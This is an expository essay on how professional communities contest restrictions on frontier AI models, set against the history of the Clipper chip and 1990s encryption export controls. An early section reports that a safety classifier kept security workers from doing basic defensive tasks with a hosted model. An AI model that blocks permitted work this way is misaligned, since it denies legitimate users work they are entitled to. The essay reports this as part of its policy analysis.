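# How researchers, security practitioners and developers contest restrictions on frontier AI models

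## Who these communities are and how their influence can be judged

In June 2026, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter asking the US government to lift an order that kept foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's AI models, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). Many of the signatories use AI models to audit software for flaws, and they thought it was dangerous to take away good defensive tools while America's adversaries were advancing.

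The letter follows a long history of researchers, security practitioners and software developers organising against limits on technology they depend on. They write open letters, file comments with regulators, lobby, sue, and sometimes switch to a substitute that nobody can take from them. In the 1990s they contested limits on encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the holder of a key can read it. Since 2023 they have contested limits on frontier models, which are among the most capable general AI models available at a given time. An access restriction is any limit on who may use such a model, or for what, whether the model's maker or a government sets it.

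### Hosted and open-weight models

How much a restriction limits users depends a great deal on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and users send it requests over the internet, so the provider keeps control after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the host's powers, which include monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. Anthropic could take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours of deciding to because both are hosted.

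An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's answers, so anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people often call these models "open source", though most are not, because the developers keep back the training data and the training pipeline. They also stress that a developer can release a hosted model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Once someone has a copy, the host's controls no longer work on it. The new holder can fine-tune it (train it further on other data), remove its safety features and pass it on.

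Open-weight models benefit both professional and malicious users. Tse and colleagues write for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models itself, so they have some stake in the question. They say security teams benefit from being able to inspect and adapt a model on their own infrastructure, without sensitive data leaving the premises. They accept that the developer then cannot see any misuse. They also point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run. They present this as a limit on malicious users, but it limits university laboratories and lone researchers just as much.

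### Four kinds of restriction

Some restrictions apply automatically to each request. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A harmless request that it blocks is a false positive. Some providers use a fallback, passing blocked requests to a less capable model. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Anthropic set up Fable 5 this way for sensitive topics such as cybersecurity and biological warfare, and on launch day security workers complained online that they could not get it to do basic defensive tasks.

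False positives are hard to avoid in security work because it is dual use. A request to find the flaw in a program looks much the same whether the person asking means to patch it or to break in. Worry about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, also gives providers a reason to err on the strict side. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts.

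Under vetted access, a model's maker or a government approves particular people or organisations for fuller use, so the argument shifts from permitted requests to permitted users. Anthropic limited Mythos to select customers because, it said, the model could surpass human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A large firm can probably satisfy a vetting process more easily than an independent researcher with no employer to vouch for her.

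Providers must comply with government orders even when they disagree with them. The June 2026 order was an export control, a rule requiring a government licence to send a technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals. Anthropic said the security concern behind it did not warrant the step, but complied by shutting the models off for all users. Governments also use voluntary measures. Ten days before the export control, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release.

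Laws on testing or release apply to more than one product. A statute may forbid breaking a digital lock, even to test what it protects, or set conditions for publishing a model's weights. Users' concern with these laws is often good-faith security research, which means testing a system for flaws so they can be fixed, while taking care to avoid harm. A researcher whose work conflicts with such a law risks a lawsuit, which is more serious than a refused request. A provider can loosen a classifier in an afternoon, but changing a statute takes much longer.

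### Who counts as a professional user community

A professional user community here means people who share a trade, use the restricted tool in it, and act together in their own names rather than as a company. A company lobby acts for the firm, so when Anthropic negotiates with the White House over its own models, that is company lobbying even if its customers want the same result. Civil-liberties and consumer groups are standing organisations that take up many issues on behalf of a broad public. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) carries the names of groups such as the Consumer Federation of America, Public Citizen and Fight for the Future.

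Consumers themselves mostly enter the argument as voters and as percentages in polls, and what they want can differ from what professionals want. CyberScoop cites a Johns Hopkins University poll from May 2026 in which 73% of respondents favoured bans on AI-generated images and video, and 75% wanted laws requiring disclosure when they are dealing with a chatbot. (Neither question touches security researchers' access to models, so the poll is no evidence that the public opposes them. It does suggest that officials who restrict AI can expect some sympathy.)

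The line between a professional community and a company lobby is blurry. Alex Stamos, who headed the June letter according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, is a former security chief of Facebook and now chief product officer at the firm Corridor. Other signatories held senior posts at Adobe and Nvidia. People in such jobs can sign in their own names even when their employers stand to gain. They differ from a lobby because they stake their own professional reputations on the argument and base it on what they know from their work.

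### Voice and exit

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of what dissatisfied people can do. They can leave for another product, organisation or country, which he called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice. For someone who uses a frontier model at work, exit means switching to a rival hosted model or an open-weight one, and voice means letters, comments and lawsuits.

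A credible threat to leave strengthens a protest, and a small game shows when. It follows the spirit of Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, who reworked Hirschman's scheme into a single formal model for political situations as different as lobbying, elections and conflict. Suppose that

- lifting a restriction is worth $B$ to the users and costs the provider $C$;
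- the best alternative model is worth $E$ to the users, where staying with the restricted model is worth 0;
- protesting costs the users $k$ in time and trouble;
- keeping the users is worth $L$ to the provider.

A protest works only if users have a better alternative ($E > 0$) and the provider would lose more from their leaving than from lifting the restriction ($L > C$). If the provider ignores the protest, users will leave only if they have a better alternative, so a provider that knows they have none can ignore the protest without losing them.

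If the alternative is too good, with $E$ greater than $B - k$, users do better to leave without protesting. With $B = 10$ and $k = 2$, they protest if the alternative is worth 5 and leave quietly if it is worth 9. Hirschman had seen something similar in Nigeria, where shippers could easily switch from rail to trucks, and the railways lost the customers who would have fought for better service.

The game is too simple because it treats protest only as a threat. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, objects to readings of Hirschman that attribute all power to easy exit. He argues that people who cannot easily leave have more reason to organise, and that their protests convey information as well as discontent. In the game's terms, a good argument can change the decision-maker's estimate of $C$, for example by showing that a restriction prevents less harm than expected. This matters most when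 the restriction comes from a government, which loses no subscription fees when researchers go elsewhere.

Among the alternatives, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*. The signatories of the June 2026 letter described China's models as "only months behind the best American models". They had a reason to make the gap sound small, but the two estimates are compatible.

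### Influence through expertise

The political scientist Peter Haas offered an explanation of why officials in international affairs listen to people who have little to threaten them with. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

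Epistemic communities gain influence when officials are uncertain. Officials facing a technical problem may not know its consequences, and so may not know what their own interests are. They turn to people who can explain the problem. Those people then frame it and propose policies, and some of them take posts in the administration, where their views outlast the original crisis. The cases in Haas's journal issue include the ozone layer, nuclear arms control and whaling. *Rethinking Epistemic Communities* (Cross, 2013) lists later studies, including some that apply the idea to European integration.

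Security researchers fit this definition fairly well. They share a standard of proof, since an attack on a program either works or it doesn't, and the goal of finding flaws and getting them fixed. AI researchers arguing over open weights fit it badly because they lack common causal beliefs; Tse and colleagues report no consensus on what risk management open-weight models need. Unlike the ozone scientists, professional users want the restricted tool for themselves, so an official who dislikes their advice can dismiss it as self-interested.

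Haas concluded that the distribution of power affects how far states follow expert networks. One of his contributors, G. John Ikenberry, studied the economic settlement after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only in areas away from intense political conflict. Anthropic's models were far from such an area in 2026, when the company was already fighting in two federal courts over the Defense Secretary's attempt to declare it a supply-chain risk.

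### Telling influence from coincidence

To say that a community influenced a decision is to claim that its wishes helped cause the decision. Three questions test this claim.

1. Did the decision move toward what the community asked?
2. Is there a record that officials or companies used its arguments?
3. Would it have happened anyway, because of commerce, courts, elections or technical change?

Political scientists have methods for this. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, reviews the main ones. Preference attainment compares the outcome with what a group wanted. In one study he describes, Schneider and Baltz took 15 legislative proposals by the European Commission and recorded where interest groups stood, where the lead ministry in each of four countries started, and where that country's final position ended up. They measured influence as

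$$|\text{group's ideal} - \text{starting position}| - |\text{group's ideal} - \text{final position}|.$$

If a group wants 10, the ministry starts at 4 and the country ends at 7, the gap shrinks from 6 to 3, so the score is 6 − 3 = 3. A positive score means the government moved toward the group. Because the method measures only outcomes, it can detect influence that worked in secret.

Preference attainment also captures a lot that isn't influence. The government may have acted for its own reasons, or because someone more powerful wanted the same thing. Groups can also get what they want without trying, which most studies of lobbying leave out. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) examines this possibility by surveying interest group leaders in eight European polities, including some whose organisations hardly lobbied at all. Dür concludes that preference attainment tends to overestimate influence.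 Simple counts can also underestimate it, since a group that wins on a fifth of the issues may have won on all those it cared about.

Process tracing follows the steps between a group's effort and the result. The researcher asks whom the group reached, how officials responded, whether its ideas turn up in the decision and whether it was satisfied afterwards. Maria Green Cowles used this method to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists influenced the Single European Act, citing the group's access to key decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. The method tends to underestimate influence because talks behind closed doors leave few traces, and a strict researcher may conclude from the lack of evidence that the group had no effect. Interviews fill the gaps only partly, because lobbyists like to claim impact and officials like to deny it.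 Dür notes that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained that the other side had the influence.

He recommends combining the two methods because they err in opposite directions. Professional communities are easier to study this way than most lobbies because so much of their work is public. When an agency cites a researcher's comment in explaining a new rule, the citation provides evidence of a link between the two, which process tracing usually lacks.

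It remains hard to separate these communities' influence from other causes. The US government lifted the June 2026 order at the end of that month, but Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, attributes the change to a Commerce Department review and to Anthropic's work with the government. Anthropic and the letter's signatories were pushing in the same direction during the same fortnight, so the date alone does not establish how much each contributed. Lifting the order also did not meet the signatories' request that the government commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks in future.

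A defeat doesn't show that a group lacked influence, because the group may have prevented a worse outcome if its opponents were lobbying too. Groups can also have influence without protesting, since decision-makers sometimes give way in advance. Dür thinks the European Commission probably does this with farm lobbies. Conversely, a loud campaign may not indicate influence, since groups also campaign to recruit or keep members. A large American project that followed lobbying on 98 issues found that a group's financial resources only weakly predicted its success, and that business did only slightly better than everyone else.

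## The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an encryption chip for telephones, nicknamed Clipper. Government agencies would hold the keys so police with legal authority could still listen in. Giving keys to a third party in this way is called key escrow. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) presented the chip as part of a voluntary programme that would make calls more private and still meet the needs of law enforcement.

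The Clipper plan grew out of a device that AT&T announced in 1992. The device cost about $1,000, sat between a telephone and its handset, and scrambled calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's published cipher. Officials worried that criminals would buy it. *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), a briefing from the FBI's director to the National Security Council, set out a plan to replace DES with a cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and code-making agency, and to buy 9,000 of the modified devices for about $9 million. AT&T agreed and recalled the DES models.

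Congress had given the executive no power over the private use of encryption, as the law professor A. Michael Froomkin explains in *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996), so officials tried to make the Clipper chip a standard by buying equipment that contained it. Anyone who wanted secure calls with the government would need the same equipment, and large orders would lower its price. Export rules added pressure to adopt the chip, because escrowed products could be exported while most other strong encryption could not.

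### How the escrow worked

Clipper used Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA designed and kept secret. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long and those of DES were 56, so someone trying every key would face $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, times as many with Skipjack. Besides protecting the cipher, the secrecy was also meant to stop outsiders from building Skipjack devices without the escrow feature.

Each chip carried a serial number, a secret unit key of its own, and a family key common to all Clipper chips. Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe how a workstation split each unit key. It generated a random 80-bit string $K_1$ and computed

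$$K_2 = K_{\text{unit}} \oplus K_1,$$

where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Either half alone is useless, but $K_1 \oplus K_2$ gives back the unit key. One half went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal technical standards, and the other to a division of the Treasury.

When two Clipper telephones connected, they agreed on a session key for that call. Each chip then sent the other a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field containing

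- the chip's serial number (32 bits);
- the session key, encrypted under the chip's unit key (80 bits);
- a checksum, a short number that lets the receiver detect errors or tampering (16 bits).

The chip encrypted the whole field under the family key, and the receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had a field with a valid checksum.

An investigator tapping the line would decrypt the law enforcement access field with the family key, read the chip's serial number, and present it with proof of legal authority to both escrow agents. Each escrow agent would supply half of the unit key, which decrypted the session key needed to decrypt the call. Froomkin points out that the same unit key would also decrypt all the target's later calls, whoever was on the other end. The procedures required investigators to erase the key when the authorised surveillance ended. They also disclaimed any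 legal rights for people whose keys leaked.

### The case for escrow

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, defended the plan in public more than anyone else outside the government. Police used court-approved wiretaps against organised crime, drug trafficking, corruption and terrorism, and she thought making every communication immune to them would be "folly", in the words of a newspaper article quoted in *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*. She argued that escrow preserved a power the police already had, under the same legal conditions. She cited government figures of 7,467 wiretaps leading to 19,259 convictions. Critics replied that the figures did not measure how many of those convictions would have failed without the wiretap.

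Denning was also one of the outside experts the government invited to examine Skipjack. They found no significant risk of a hidden trapdoor or of a successful attack by any known method. But when she answered objections in *Re: Dorothy Denning at it again* (1994), she had not finished reviewing the escrow system, the part that worried most opponents. She and Smid describe elaborate safeguards for it, which require two people to open any safe, log every key release and prevent anyone from ever seeing a key.

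The FBI and the NSA had somewhat different goals. The FBI wanted its domestic wiretaps to keep working. The intelligence agencies, according to the newsletter of the Computing Research Association (CRA), did not want to repeat what had happened with DES, which gave people all over the world a strong cipher. A secret cipher in sealed hardware served both goals.

Opponents asked why a criminal would use a telephone that the police could decode. Denning answered that the market might make escrow the normal choice, according to Elon University's collection of 1990s predictions. Government purchases, easier export and the need to communicate with everyone else could spread escrowed products until criminals used them too. Her argument depended on people buying the chip, because if few did, criminals would have plenty of other encryption to choose from.

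### The campaign against it

NIST asked for public comments on the proposed standard in July 1993. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group for computer users, objected to it "in all of its parts" and collected other objections by e-mail. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) lists 298 comments from industry and individuals, 225 of which the EFF had forwarded. Nearly all opposed the standard. Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals objected to the secret cipher, and NIST replied that publishing it would defeat the escrow. Others asked who would hold the keys and how, and NIST replied that this was beyond the scope of the rule.

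Opponents disagreed about how much to concede. In December 1993 an EFF-led coalition of more than 50 companies and groups wrote to President Clinton. Sobel (1993), in *CPSR Letter to Clinton*, quotes the coalition's "tentative acceptance" of Clipper's encryption scheme, provided that it was a voluntary alternative. Writing for the EFF, McCandlish (1993), in *DPSWG Crypto-Policy Statement to White House*, insisted that there was no deal and that the letter mainly aimed to end export controls on mass-market encryption.

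Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a membership organisation, coordinated a letter to Clinton, dated 24 January 1994, asking him to withdraw the proposal. The signatories rejected it "even on a voluntary basis" because they thought the government's weight in the market would leave competing standards little chance. The version that CPSR (1994) released lists 41 names, 18 of them as cryptographers and security experts. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who invented public-key cryptography, signed the letter, as did Ronald Rivest of MIT and the EFF's Jerry Berman.

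CPSR then opened the letter to everyone. According to its *Electronic Petition to Oppose Clipper*, people signed by e-mailing the words "I oppose Clipper". CPSR's *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House* (1994), dated 29 April, reports more than 47,000 signatures from nearly 3,000 internet sites. Signatures came from people at more than 1,300 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Apple and AT&T itself, and almost a thousand came from government and military sites.

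The programmers on the Cypherpunks mailing list, who wrote privacy software and distrusted official promises, made Clipper their main subject and held emergency meetings about it. When Matt Blaze found a hole in the escrow system, his colleague Steve Bellovin posted a summary to the list, *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (1994), before Blaze's paper was available online.

### Blaze and the 16-bit checksum

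Matt Blaze worked at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the company making the Clipper telephone. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), he recalls that he and Bellovin posted a neutral summary of an NSA briefing online, and that the agency then invited him to its headquarters. He came home with a prototype of Tessera, a plug-in card for encrypting e-mail and files that used the same escrow design. The NSA agreed that he could publish whatever he found.

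Blaze wanted to know how the hardware forced a user to send a genuine access field. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) reports that he first tried changing one bit of the field and reusing a field from an earlier session, and that the card rejected both. But the receiving chip does not have the sender's unit key, so it can check only the checksum, not the encrypted session key or the serial number.

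A 16-bit checksum has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible values. Decrypting a random 128-bit string with the family key gives more random bits, so about one random string in 65,536 will happen to carry a checksum that fits. The user doesn't need to know the family key, because his own card will test each string for him. Blaze's card took 38 milliseconds per test, so the average search would take

$$65{,}536 \times 0.038\ \text{s} \approx 2{,}490\ \text{s},$$

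or about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working together would need less than 45 seconds.

The user then sends the string that passed the check in place of the real field. The other person's unmodified device accepts it, and the two communicate with full Skipjack encryption. A wiretapper who opens the field finds random bits where the serial number and session key should be. Blaze used this method to build a working file-storage program.

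The new threat was that one person could evade escrow alone, while communicating with people who had done nothing to evade it. Two people who both modified their equipment had easier methods, including not sending the field at all. The attack did not let anyone read other people's messages, and it did not weaken Skipjack. It was too slow for a telephone call, and Denning and Smid add that the AT&T telephone had no interface for testing strings and timed out if a valid field didn't arrive promptly.

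*The New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page. *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (Ferguson, 1994) forwarded NIST's reply to the Cypherpunks. In it, NIST argued that the designers had known about the weakness and accepted it. Industry had opposed any checksum, because equipment is harder to use when a field must arrive without errors, and had agreed to one only if the field stayed within 128 bits. The designers had also lengthened the serial number from 25 to 32 bits to make room for several manufacturers. Adding those seven bits to the checksum instead would have made the search 128 times as long, nearly four days on Blaze's card. A 32-bit checksum would have extended the search to about five years.

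NIST also said that anyone evading the police would more likely use a device without escrow or add a second layer of encryption. That was a fair answer to Blaze, but it conceded what opponents had argued since 1993, that criminals would get around escrow.

### Sales and successors

AT&T was the only company that built a full product around Clipper. Blaze's note to a photograph, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, records that the government was the only major customer and that most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years. NIST had estimated that escrow would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. The running cost alone comes to almost $1,800 a year for each of the 9,000 telephones in the FBI's plan, more than the price of the telephone. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* describes the chip as defunct by 1996, although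 NIST did not formally withdraw the standard until 2015.

The administration continued to pursue key escrow after the Clipper chip. In 1994 Vice President Gore suggested that certified private agents might hold keys instead of the government, and the administration developed this idea into software key escrow, which opponents called "Clipper II". A firm could export encryption with keys of up to 64 bits if, among other things, it kept its source code secret and made the product refuse to communicate with unescrowed systems. A December 1995 draft required each escrow agent to employ someone with a secret-level security clearance. Froomkin thought the conditions would probably make such products uncompetitive. Britain pursued its own government escrow protocol. *The GCHQ Protocol and its Problems* found several weaknesses in it, including difficulty replacing compromised keys.

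By then officials preferred the term "key recovery". The fullest technical response was *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), by Abelson, Anderson and nine colleagues, including Blaze, Diffie, Rivest and Bellovin. They examined government access to keys in general, whereas Blaze had earlier analyzed a particular chip. They argued that any system with such access must be less secure than the same system without it, because it adds a second way to read messages, collects keys where a thief or corrupt insider can reach them, and keeps keys that the two parties would otherwise destroy after use. The argument applied whether government or private agents held the keys, and a longer checksum would not remove these risks.

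### How much the opponents changed

The January letter failed in the short run. Eleven days later, the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) announced that the Commerce Secretary had approved the standard. In the same statement, the White House promised to work with industry on alternatives to the chip. This was almost three months before CPSR delivered the petition, and Blaze had not yet written his paper.

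Events over the next few months fit the opponents' account better. CPSR delivered the petition in late April, and Blaze's finding reached the press around the beginning of June. By July the administration was "already backing away from Clipper", according to notes from a 2005 MIT course. The petition and Blaze's result left different records, which help separate their effects.

The comments and the petition influenced policy. Froomkin links the switch to private escrow agents with public objections to the government holding the keys. Officials changed who would hold the keys, although the letter and the petition had asked them to drop the plan.

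The one documented technical effect of Blaze's result was that the NSA strengthened escrow by adding safeguards against his attack to the production cards. The card he attacked, later renamed Fortezza, also did better than the telephone he had not attacked. The Defense Department adopted the card for its messaging system, with a projected two million users. If the flaw had been decisive, the card should have been hurt first. Blaze's own account deserves some weight because it plays down his influence. He allows that his paper may have hastened Clipper's end but thinks escrow would have failed without it, because the key database was a target for thieves and because Clipper needed special hardware when software was making encryption almost free.

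The lack of buyers explains most of the outcome. Fortezza's customer could order its staff to use the card, whereas Clipper needed customers who were free to refuse. Price was part of the reason they refused, since AT&T also made versions of the telephone without escrow and the government was still the only major customer for the line. But the campaign probably mattered too. The people who signed the petition worked at the companies that would have had to build Clipper into their products or buy it for it to succeed, and they had told the public why they didn't trust it. Those companies could refuse the chip without penalty because the standard was voluntary, whereas software firms needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad.

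## Encryption export controls and their relaxation, 1991 to 2000

Software firms needed an export licence because US law classed encryption with weapons. After the Second World War, armies and governments bought nearly all serious cipher equipment, so the State Department listed all of it as munitions, whatever its use. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) describe how this affected sellers. Both worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in exports.

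The State Department licensed munitions one sale at a time, and approval could take weeks or months. Exporters had to name the final customer, but firms that sold through resellers often didn't know who that was. The Commerce Department had looser rules for dual-use goods such as vehicles and photocopiers. It could approve whole categories of product for whole groups of countries, and it considered whether buyers could get the same thing from a foreign supplier.

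Munitions law had no such test. Exporters also couldn't challenge the classification in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Disclosing encryption software to a foreigner counted as an export even inside the United States, so a talk at an American conference could require a licence.

By the 1980s banks and businesses also needed encryption, but officials could not separate military ciphers from civilian ones as they separated artillery from hunting rifles, because a cipher good enough for a large bank transfer could also protect a top-secret message. Officials used key length as the dividing line.

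### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. Products that used either of two RSA ciphers would get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

A key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The last column below shows how long that would take at 88 billion keys a second, the speed of a machine the EFF built in 1998. On average, the machine would find the key in half the time shown.

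| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits (DES) | $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ years |

Going from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the number of possible keys by 65,536. Trying every 128-bit key would take about nine billion times the age of the universe.

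In 1992 a personal computer needed about a month to break a 40-bit key. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) estimated in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that a $400 plug-in card could do it in five hours, at about eight cents a key over the card's life. They thought a message then needed a 75-bit key to withstand a well-funded attacker. Because computing power was doubling every 18 months, protecting the message for 20 years would take about 14 more bits. They recommended keys of at least 90 bits, and longer keys cost almost nothing extra to use.

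The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had hired these cryptographers to write the estimate, according to the IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996). This makes it harder to tell expert influence from company lobbying, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Allowing the export of encryption with 40-bit keys was still a concession by the NSA. Diffie and Landau point out that an interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a message. If even a few percent of the world's traffic were weakly encrypted, the system could no longer sort messages quickly enough and its disks would fill up.

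### Weaker security at home and on the web

The export limit also weakened the encryption Americans used. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building two versions of a product was expensive and made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was worse, so many firms built only the weaker version.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, built two versions, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. But it could not offer the 128-bit version for download. In an August 1995 post to the Bugtraq security mailing list, Perry Metzger claimed that 99% of the public therefore had the 40-bit version. He was making an argument and had no survey to support the figure. That month a researcher in France recovered the key to a recorded Netscape session in eight days, using computers he already had access to.

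The web paid for the export rules long after they changed. Netscape's protocol for secure connections, SSL, included "export-grade" options with 40-bit message keys and 512-bit public keys. (Public-key ciphers need much longer keys because attackers have shortcuts.) Many programs kept these options after nobody needed them. In 2015 researchers found two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that work roughly as follows:

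1. The attacker sits between a browser and a website and alters the messages with which they agree on a cipher.
2. The two end up using an export-grade key, although both support stronger ones.
3. The attacker breaks the weak key and reads the traffic, including passwords.

Export-related attacks threatened up to 37% of the secure web servers that browsers trusted in 2015, according to InfoconDB's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, attribute the flaws behind these attacks directly to the decision to make separate domestic and export versions. They wrote as advocates of strong encryption, but the technical record supports them on this point.

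### Publishing the code

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. People uploaded it only to U.S. sites, but copies soon spread abroad. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of illegal export and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

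Prosecutors gave no reason for not charging Zimmermann. Diffie and Landau suspect that the decision had something to do with a book MIT Press had published containing PGP's source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The book's typeface made it easy to scan the code back into a file, and the government did not try to stop publication. Their guess is reasonable, because it would have been awkward to prosecute Zimmermann for a program that anyone could legally mail abroad on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a later version and turned it into a working program.

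### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* and a disk containing its source code. The department allowed the book but required a licence for the disk. Karn sued, arguing that this violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

A federal court in Washington dismissed Karn's claims in 1996. It held that the government was regulating what the disk could do, and that whether the controls were wise was a foreign policy question, "not one into which this Court can or will delve". After the Commerce Department took over the controls, it too refused Karn a licence, and the court ordered a hearing on whether the disk differed from the printed pages. Karn never won a ruling that the controls were unconstitutional.

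Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued in February 1995 for the right to publish a cipher he had written. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel became the first judge to hold that source code is speech. She later struck down the State Department's licensing rules, and then the Commerce Department's, as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision by two votes to one.

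The panel applied an older test for censorship, under which a licensing system for speech must limit how long officials can hold speech back, allow quick review by a judge, and make the censor go to court and prove the case. The panel found the export rules met none of these conditions. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool, since most people use it to protect their messages and very few use it to express ideas.

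The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor on 30 September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government issued new rules, and the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court. In February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code. He argued that the new rules were still too strict, but Judge Patel ruled in 2003 that he had no standing to sue, meaning no injury of his own for the court to remedy, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

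Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that the programs needed licences but that a textbook chapter containing code did not. A district court ruled against him in 1998, calling source code "inherently functional". In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left the lower court to decide whether the export rules were unconstitutional. This is the only appeals ruling in favour of code as speech from the three cases that still stands. The government had relaxed the rules three months before it.

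### Breaking the ciphers in public

RSA Data Security ran contests to find out how long exportable encryption would withstand attack. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, broke the 40-bit challenge in three and a half hours with about 250 idle university computers. The decoded message read "This is why you should use a longer key." Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, reported a speed of 100 billion keys an hour, at which trying every possible key would have taken 11 hours.

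The EFF targeted DES, which used 56-bit keys. Officials had said that breaking one DES message would take months on a network of computers worth millions of dollars. The EFF built a machine from custom chips and an ordinary personal computer in under a year for less than $250,000. In July 1998 the machine found the key to RSA's DES challenge in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. The EFF published the full design only in a printed book, because posting it online might have been a crime.

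Blaze and colleagues had forecast that $300,000 worth of custom chips would find a DES key in three hours on average, but the EFF's machine would have averaged nearly five days. It still refuted the official claim, as it was built to do. In January 1999, the EFF and a worldwide network of volunteers' computers together tested 240 billion keys a second and solved the next challenge in under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

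Two months after the EFF's first success, the administration allowed exports of 56-bit products without the conditions it had previously attached. The timing suggests a connection, but the White House attributed the decision to "several months" of talks with industry, police and privacy groups, which probably began before the machine's debut. The machine more clearly made the concession less valuable, because a small charity had just publicly broken the cipher the government was freeing, and customers were asking for 128 bits.

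### Lobbying and foreign software

In March 1996 Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act. The 1999 version would have ended licensing for most civilian encryption after a 15-day technical review, and barred the federal government from requiring key escrow, the arrangement behind the Clipper chip. It had 258 co-sponsors, a majority of the House but about 30 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Five committees each approved a different version, and the Armed Services and Intelligence versions would have allowed strict controls.

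Companies did most of the lobbying for the bill. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition of firms, trade associations and advocacy groups, helped build support in both parties. Supporters could cite a 1998 estimate by the Economic Strategy Institute that the controls would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, a wide range that reflected how hard it was to estimate lost sales. Cryptographers supplied much of the technical argument, but members of Congress were more likely to hear it from employers in their districts.

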